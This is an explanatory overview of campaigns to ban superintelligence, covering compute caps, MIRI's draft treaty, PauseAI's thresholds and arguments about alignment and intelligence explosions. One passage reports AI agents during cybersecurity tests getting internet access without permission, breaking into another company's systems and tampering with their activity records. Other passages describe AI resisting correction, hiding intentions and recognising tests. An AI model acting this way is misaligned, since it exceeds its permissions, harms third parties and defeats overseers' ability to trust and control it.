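# Calls to ban superintelligence and shut down frontier AI development

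## What a ban on advanced AI would cover, and how absolute it can be

Calls to ban superintelligence are demands that governments prohibit building artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some of the people making them also want to end frontier development, meaning the training of any AI model at or beyond the present limit of capability. The idea of halting AI development reached a wide public in March 2023, and by 2026 there were protest movements, a draft treaty and a bill in the US Congress. Ban advocates (everyone who wants superintelligence prohibited, whether permanently or until certain conditions are met) disagree about how much to forbid and whether the prohibition should ever end.

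### How companies make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers run an algorithm that feeds the network examples and adjusts the connections when its output is wrong, rather than writing the rules it uses to answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or correct solutions to mathematics problems that a computer can check.

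The whole computation is called a training run, and it is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that the largest known run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than ten times what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. Training compute for the biggest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could have done 23 runs of that size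 every month.

Training runs for frontier AI need buildings, chips and a power supply that outsiders can find. An obvious way to write a ban is therefore to set a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of computing operations anyone may use to train a model.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as humans across most cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), sets the level at the median human. It counts a system as superintelligent only if, in virtually every field, the system would beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. This excludes a program that is superhuman only at Go.

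Other definitions set a lower bar. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition, until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support, on AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system better than any individual scientist but weaker than a whole research field would be superintelligence under the institute's definition but not under DeepMind's, so a law that used DeepMind's definition would permit a system the statement's signatories want prohibited. Some campaigners also use "AGI" for anything smarter than humans, so their "ban on AGI" may be what others would call a ban on superintelligence.

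How long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) counts both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement.

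Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, spell out the mechanism. A leading company employs thousands of researchers. If AI systems reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's do, the computers such a company already has could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These would improve the software, and the improved software would in turn do more and better research on the same chips. Against this works the familiar fact that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort, for the situation after AI has taken over all of the research:

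- if *r* is below 1, progress fades over time;
- if *r* equals 1, it continues at a constant rate;
- if *r* is above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Estimates from historical data in three subfields of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Researchers have to test ideas by running experiments, and nobody yet knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that six years of progress would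 be compressed into two in the next few years, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also found the field divided. The disagreement affects how a ban should be drafted. If superintelligence could follow AGI within months, a ban that waits for AGI may come too late, and there is a case for forbidding some of the research that leads up to AGI.

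### Alignment and the argument for stopping

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. It can fail because the developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Alignment can also fail when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead.

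The basic argument for a ban extends such failures to systems smarter than people. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, argues that AI can surpass human intelligence because computers are faster than brains, have more memory and are easy to enlarge. To carry out long and difficult projects, an AI has to keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles, whether or not it has anything like human desires. Present training methods shape a system's behaviour but don't let engineers choose or check its goals, so a superintelligent system would probably end up with goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources, so such a system would tend to resist correction and compete with people for what they need. If it were much more capable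 than people, it would win. Human control would end, and quite possibly human life, so developers could not learn from the mistake and try again.

Each step has its critics. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat the tendency to seek power as following only under certain assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that current systems could not bring about a loss of control. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident that is more relevant to how AI systems behave than to what they are able to do. OpenAI had given some 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents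 coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that AI systems can act together against their operators' instructions without anyone having planned it, but not whether people could permanently lose control of such systems.

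### The two public statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A week later, when the letter had about 1,100 signatures, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI declined to sign and called instead for an indefinite,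 worldwide halt.

The letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. Its text disclaims any pause on AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) add that systems already on the market could stay in use. The scope of the pause was also imprecise. The letter covers systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQs cover models "larger" than GPT-4, and a smaller model built with better methods can be more powerful than a larger one. The letter called for a six-month pause, but the signatories also wrote that powerful systems should be developed only once there is confidence that their effects will be positive. They did not say what should happen if the six months ended before there was such confidence. No pause took place, and training runs kept growing.

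The second statement avoided these difficulties because it was much less demanding. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The heads of companies building frontier models could sign because the statement described a danger without proposing a halt to development.

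The models have since changed a great deal. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as computer-checked and 17 million lines long. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, and that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

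### Four questions to ask of any ban

Two people who both say "ban superintelligence" may want quite different laws. They may disagree about what to forbid, what would lift the ban, which partial measures to accept in the meantime, and what downsides of the ban to tolerate.

The scope of a ban on advanced AI is hard to define. One option is to cap the computation used in training, but training methods keep improving. Genewein and colleagues put the long-run improvement at about threefold a year, with some estimates nearer sixfold, so the same performance needs a third or a sixth of the computation a year later. A model that today requires ten times the permitted FLOP would fit under an unchanged cap after about two years at the slower rate, or some fifteen months at the faster one. Legislators would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on training methods. Developers can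 also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a cap on training does not limit. A ban could instead prohibit a given level of ability, but someone would have to measure ability before the system is dangerous, and current models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

A condition for lifting a ban needs to specify what must be shown and to whom. "Safe beyond a reasonable doubt" sets a standard of proof but doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met. If nobody has the authority to declare it met, or if no evidence could meet it, a conditional ban will be permanent in practice.

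Partial measures stop short of a full ban. Chan and colleagues suggest several that governments could consider, including compulsory reporting on how far companies have automated their research, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. Ban advocates may welcome these measures as protection and as tools that a later ban could use. Or they may reject the measures on the ground that setting rules for building superintelligence with care means accepting that companies may build it.

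A ban could delay medical cures that faster AI research might produce years or decades sooner. It would also give governments new powers, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Enforcing the ban against a country that refused to join might require sanctions or force. Two people could sign the same petition even if one would accept any of these drawbacks to prevent extinction and the other would weigh each drawback against the odds of extinction.

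An example helps distinguish the terms for how absolute a ban is. Suppose a town council is worried about an old footbridge. If it closes the bridge and makes no provision for reopening it, that is a permanent ban. If it closes the bridge until an independent engineer certifies the structure, that is a conditional ban, and the certification is the lifting condition. If it leaves the bridge open but resolves to close it when the river reaches a red mark on the pillar, the river reaching that mark is the trigger.

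The conditional ban and the trigger can rest on the same worry, but they differ in what happens when no new information comes in. Under the conditional ban, the bridge stays shut until whoever wants it open produces the evidence. With a trigger, people keep crossing until someone reads the mark and acts on it. How safe that is depends on how fast the river rises. A mark near the top of the pillar is enough if the river rises slowly, but if it can flood overnight, the council has to set the mark very low or close the bridge before the rain starts. Ban advocates who expect fast recursive self-improvement think AI is like the river that can flood overnight.

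## Yudkowsky and MIRI's call for a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had been warning about superhuman AI for about twenty years when he declined to sign the open letter of March 2023. He explained why on 29 March in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He wrote that the letter understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little to solve it. MIRI has since turned his demands, some of them softened, into a draft treaty with numerical limits, an inspectorate and rules on the use of force.

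### The demands of March 2023

Yudkowsky's first demand is an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, and he describes no test for lifting it. He objects to building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge, but allows that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough preparation and new scientific insight. He thinks the moratorium must be worldwide because he expects a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone, wherever it is built.

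Yudkowsky allows no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argues that if the policy starts in the United States, China has to see that the Americans are trying to prevent a dangerous technology and are not seeking an advantage. A ban that exempted the Pentagon's projects would be unlikely to persuade anyone of that.

Governments would also shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would cap the computation anyone may use in training, and lower the cap over time as algorithms become more efficient. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the cap or for the size of a "large" cluster. Taken literally, the shutdown would also end much of the use of existing models, because companies run them in the same kind of data centre. He doesn't say what should happen to the services that depend on them.

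The last demands are for countries to make immediate agreements that stop the prohibited work from moving abroad. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike. They should state openly that they rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

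Yudkowsky counts partial measures as gains but won't give up any of his main demand to get them. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed the letter. He didn't sign it himself because he thought the public should hear what survival would take, and he knew of no plan for survival that needed only six months. He also said that if he could write the law freely, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided it wasn't trained on text from the internet or to the point where it starts talking or planning. He would drop that exemption at once if it complicated the issue even slightly.

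### The reasoning, and where it is open to attack

Yudkowsky worries less about AI that matches people than about what happens once it surpasses them. He argues that nobody can calculate the critical thresholds in advance, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He expects the contest that followed to be as unequal as a chess game between a ten-year-old and a top program. In his view, the AI would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and it could use those laboratories to build its first physical tools. This route is speculative, and a critic can fairly ask how many failed experiments it would need and who would notice them. But the argument needs only one route, of any kind, that a much more capable AI would find and people would fail to block.

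The second step is that nobody has a working theory of alignment. Yudkowsky thinks developers could in principle make an AI care about people, but that they do not know how. He wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI do the alignment research, and that Google's DeepMind had no plan at all. The best support for this step comes from a later MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Researchers can sometimes identify patterns inside a network that go with particular inputs or outputs, but they cannot say with any certainty why the network made a given choice, or what it would do in a situation unlike its training. Developers also still fail at much easier tasks, such as stopping models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks, or producing forbidden output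 when a request is worded the right way.

The main objection draws on OpenAI's old plan to have AI systems about as able as human researchers solve alignment before anyone builds stronger ones. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones are more dangerous to create. The plan also requires early systems to be trustworthy, or people to get useful work out of untrustworthy ones. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work with far more caution than the field shows today, but call it an irresponsible gamble. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's and easier to defend. A reader who thinks automated alignment research has a fair chance of working can still accept it if a halt would do less harm than losing the gamble.

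Yudkowsky then repeats MIRI's general claim that developers get only one try. He adds that regulators would shut the field down tomorrow if they held it to the standards for an ordinary road bridge. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* objected that the organisation's overall view relies on a very fast rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. If people first had three years of working with near-human systems, the commenter argued, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over. During those years developers could make survivable mistakes and correct their methods.

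The events of 2026 are relevant to this objection but do not settle it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that OpenAI's agents first escaped in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the company gave its first partial account at the end of July. People survived the incident and have studied it since, which is what the objection predicts. However, Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. The main question is whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, since an agent too weak to get away with deception may behave quite differently from one that can.

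The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is his estimate of time. More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he says that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. This estimate of thirty years or more rests only on analogy. He doesn't explain why safety should need half the time that capability needed, and both the number of researchers and their tools have changed since the 1950s. Still, six months is far too short if the problem is anything like as hard as building the systems was. Scher and colleagues argue from uncertainty instead. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so governments should prepare for one that could last decades and can shorten it if the work goes well.

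Finally, Yudkowsky explains why the industry cannot stop by itself. Many researchers privately expect a catastrophe, he writes, but keep working because they believe others would carry on if they resigned. Only an outside authority that binds everyone can break this pattern. States can fall into the same race as companies, so MIRI's later work deals mostly with how rivals could check on one another.

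From these steps Yudkowsky concludes that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth will die. Most experts who have given numbers are much less sure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. They also cite estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10–25%). Their own case for a halt therefore starts from 10%, a risk they say no nuclear power regulator would tolerate. More people could support a halt on that basis, but they would also have to weigh its downsides, which hardly matter if extinction is nearly certain.

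### State force and private violence

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* came up at a White House press briefing, and its sentence about airstrikes attracted more attention than the rest of the article. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good they can, one commenter under a copy of the article objected to asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even on nuclear powers. The commenter saw the proposal as a warning against "naive utilitarianism", the habit of following a calculation about consequences to whatever extreme it leads.

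Yudkowsky answered his critics in two notes, now appended to copies of the TIME article. In the first, dated 30 March 2023, he argued that every law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and an effective treaty may require sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He had stated these consequences so that opponents could argue honestly that the treaty was not worth them. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he thinks restrictive planning laws are wrong but does not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. He wrote that calling his proposal "violence" therefore misused the word and might even encourage actual terrorism.

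In the second note, from 31 March, Yudkowsky denied having proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, and said the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He thought the allies should announce this well in advance, because wars start when one side wrongly expects the other to back down.

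The distinction refutes the charge that he was inviting individuals to attack companies, but it is a weaker defense of the strikes themselves. A citizen who breaks a planning law is subject to that law, while a country that never signed a treaty has not accepted its rules. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten to strike an outsider, but he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt his policy and that he expected everyone to die.

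### From the article to a book and a treaty

MIRI had spent most of its existence on the technical problem of alignment. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier development "for a very long time". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Barnett and Scher compared several possible courses, including light regulation much like today's, an attempt by one country to gain control over AI worldwide, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects. They judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every case except the one where countries build the means to halt AI development and then use them.

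Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. According to *AI Ethics*, a page about the book from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, they set out to learn how to align advanced AI with human interests and concluded that nobody really knows how. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone everywhere will die. Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2023, but the book's wording makes its conditions clearer. The claim does not cover superintelligence built with quite different techniques or a far better understanding of AI.

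The book's website hosts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors say they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law and call their numbers guesses. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised text in the longer edition of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Both texts have fifteen articles and set mostly the same limits, but they differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

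### What the treaty would forbid

Article I of the draft treaty requires each member state not to build superintelligence, to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from building it, and to permit nothing that would "materially advance" towards it. The treaty has an unusual definition of superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the drafters added a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

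The limits in Article IV form three bands:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the agency that administers the treaty.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the member state must report the run before it starts, hand over the training code and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. The agency may then monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour.
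- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the agency has granted an exception.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, including any further training of a model that predates the treaty. Nobody can recall the many powerful models that are already public, so the limit is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

These limits are low. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the permitted maximum, and according to the 2025 agreement paper, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025. The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a level at which models seemed harmless with 2025 algorithms, and left some margin for progress.

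Under Article V, every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must move into declared facilities within 120 days. In 2025 such a cluster cost about $500,000, so few private individuals own one. The limit is twice the size that the book calls clearly safe. The agreement paper explains the limit by calculating that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10²² FLOP in just over a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stays below the size limit can therefore train small models freely, but would find it impractical to train a prohibited one in secret.

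The calculation holds only if algorithms do not improve. If they became three times more efficient each year, then after one year sixteen chips could train a model to match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model in about eight months. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested in a December 2025 analysis that the efficiency gain in matching existing models might be 60-fold a year, in which case the same sixteen chips would need twelve days.

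This is why Article VIII restricts research, the part of the plan Scher and colleagues say they like least. They note that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions cover any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise their abilities or efficiency. They also cover training spread over many small sites, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An international office would sort this work into a monitored category and a banned one. Member states could not let anyone fund, teach or publish banned research. Inspectors could interview people who used to work in the field and track their employment and whereabouts.

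The November version is narrower. It restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and expressly permits work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling. It also drops "whereabouts" from the list of things to monitor but keeps employment. These changes reduce the intrusion but make it harder for officials to judge which research to restrict, since a method invented for medical AI may also improve general systems.

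The treaty is more lenient towards existing AI than the 2023 article. Yudkowsky wanted the large clusters shut down, whereas the treaty lets data centres stay open under inspection, and their owners may keep the chips and continue running existing models. Owners have to switch the chips off only if inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing. The treaty also allows exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses the agency considers safe. These are much broader than the biology exception that Yudkowsky was ready to drop. Military data centres are also covered, although inspectors could use less intrusive methods there.

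Scher and colleagues admit that if the chips are left in place, a government that decided to break the agreement could start training at once, whereas rebuilding a chip industry from nothing might take it a decade or more. The agreement would also let existing models keep running, based on their judgement in August 2025 that such models were not obviously able to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now that AI completes so much of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. A treaty signed now would have to police the training of new models and also what existing models work on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

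### Who decides, who may strike and how a state leaves

The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modeled on existing bodies for nuclear and chemical weapons. The November agreement puts the United States and China in charge and leaves much of the verification to their intelligence services, with a smaller technical body to coordinate.

| | Draft treaty | November 2025 agreement |
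|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | Both must agree, and each can veto the technical body |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency has not replied within 30 days, though it can extend the period | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
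| Exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, subject to veto |
| Amendments | No member state may object | The council alone |

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for starting with the United States and China. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. Both countries are therefore indispensable, and together they could probably bring in almost everyone else. This arrangement would make members unequal, since other states could recommend amendments but the council could ignore them.

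The voting rules also affect how firmly the ban would hold. In both texts, the head of the technical staff can change the computing thresholds immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Under the draft treaty, a majority of the council could also raise the compute cap, and enough increases would undo most of the ban without a formal amendment. Under the agreement, either the United States or China could block an increase, but either could also block a permanent reduction, which better algorithms may make necessary every year.

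Article XII, on "protective actions", puts Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes into legal form and is almost identical in both versions of the treaty. A member state with credible evidence that anyone, including a country outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also limit harm to civilians where practical, state publicly what would end the operation, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The drafters base these powers on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which is their answer to the problem of countries that do not sign, a problem Yudkowsky's notes had left open. Whether that right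 covers a strike on a data centre years before any attack is contested, and the treaty's members can settle the question only among themselves.

The text does not mention accepting a risk of nuclear war. Members promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, but a nuclear power outside the treaty makes no such promise, so the risk Yudkowsky named remains. The review procedure also has a gap. A state may act before the council judges whether the action was necessary and proportionate. Because both council members must agree on decisions, a finding against an American strike would, on a plain reading, need America's own vote.

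Any state may withdraw after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula familiar from arms control. During those twelve months, the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to protective action afterwards. The drafters say they found little precedent for such terms, and mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions. A state determined to build superintelligence would presumably keep its chips and ignore the withdrawal procedure.

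Both texts are of unlimited duration, and no article names a condition that would end the ban. The wording alone comes close to a permanent ban, but MIRI intends something different. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and Scher and colleagues suggest, outside the legal text, that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a record of success over many years and strong safeguards against misuse were in place. People disagree about whether anyone could ever meet these conditions.

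### The position in 2026

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the three training thresholds and the limit of 16 H100s. In its description of itself, MIRI says the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. In September, Soares (2026) again urged immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of international cooperation on AI. The memo is relevant to the obvious objection that China would never join, but official willingness to talk about governance is still far short of admitting American inspectors to Chinese data centres.

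MIRI has become more willing to describe intermediate steps. A note to the draft treaty says governments might prefer to start with measures that let AI research continue but keep open the option of stopping it later. The note advises against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late, though MIRI's governance team was working on such proposals in case they proved useful. The November paper then sets out six stages. The first is a joint American and Chinese declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Confidential disclosures and advance notice of major training runs follow, then negotiated limits, and the full agreement comes in the fourth stage. In the fifth, governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth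 the world builds it safely. The paper calls this sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the May summary, MIRI presents a shorter version as a plausible path to adoption and says it does not expect governments to go straight to the full agreement.

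## PauseAI's conditional pause and StopAI's permanent ban

MIRI writes mainly for governments and the people who advise them. Two protest groups, PauseAI and StopAI, try to get ordinary citizens to demand a halt. They disagree about whether the halt should ever end and whether protesters may break the law to achieve it.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, two months after the open letter that inspired its name. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and that the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, is now its largest single funder. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs a separate American organisation called PauseAI US.

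### PauseAI's treaty and its thresholds

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wanted every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's approval to start training runs above a certain size, and separate approval to deploy finished models.

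PauseAI's example of that size is 1 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a network), which is very low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every word or word fragment in the training text. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. If PauseAI adopted its example as the threshold, many university groups would need an international agency's permission for their experiments.

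The pause itself has much higher thresholds, covering any general AI system that has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The compute threshold is ten times MIRI's ceiling and about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. PauseAI would allow training systems covered by the pause only if someone can guarantee their safety. The pause excludes narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

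PauseAI thinks superintelligence is too powerful for a single company or country to control, so it would permit even a safe system only under strong democratic control. It also accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution. In that case, it thinks governments should never allow anyone to train superintelligent systems, which would make its conditional pause permanent.

PauseAI does not explain what would count as a guarantee, or who would declare the problem unsolvable. Decades of failure would look much the same whether the problem was very hard or impossible. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this difficulty as a reason to worry about any rule that makes companies prove their systems safe. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so companies might fail to meet the standard for decades or perhaps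 centuries. PauseAI's own text already accepts this possibility, so the objection will mainly persuade supporters who expected a short pause.

PauseAI also plans for a time when a few thousand dollars, or even a home computer, might be enough to train a potentially superintelligent model. Inspecting data centres would then achieve little. PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting progress in computer hardware and limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, much as they ban illegal pornography. MIRI's treaty contains similar restrictions on research, but PauseAI offers them only as ideas for later.

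### How the wording changed

PauseAI (2025) revised the proposal in February of that year to ask for a "temporary pause". The revision also replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 had scored roughly the same. The limits on parameters and FLOP stayed the same.

The new exam threshold, unlike a fixed compute limit, would keep up with better training methods without being amended. If training efficiency improves at its long-run rate of about threefold a year, developers could match GPT-4 with about a twenty-seventh of its computation three years later. GPT-4 took around 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of about 4 × 10²³ FLOP would then reach the same score and be covered by the pause. But the agency would have to predict the score before training began, and a developer could lower it by leaving some of the exam's subjects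 out of the training data.

PauseAI also lost patience with diplomacy after three international summits on AI safety produced nothing legally binding. The 2025 version therefore calls for a new treaty-making process that is fast, involves the United States and China, has the support of all countries, and gives no single country a veto. These requirements are hard to combine. If no country can block the treaty, some may face rules they never accepted, and the United States and China are the least likely to submit to that. MIRI's agreement of November 2025 avoids this problem by giving both of them a veto.

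The 2026 charter of PauseAI Global, the group's international organisation, sets yet another condition for ending the pause. The organisation asks for a pause until binding international safety standards are in place, so that legislation has time to catch up, and says it is not asking for a permanent stop to AI development. Governments could agree on binding standards before anyone knows how to align a superintelligent system. The pause would then end under the charter's wording but continue under the proposal's.

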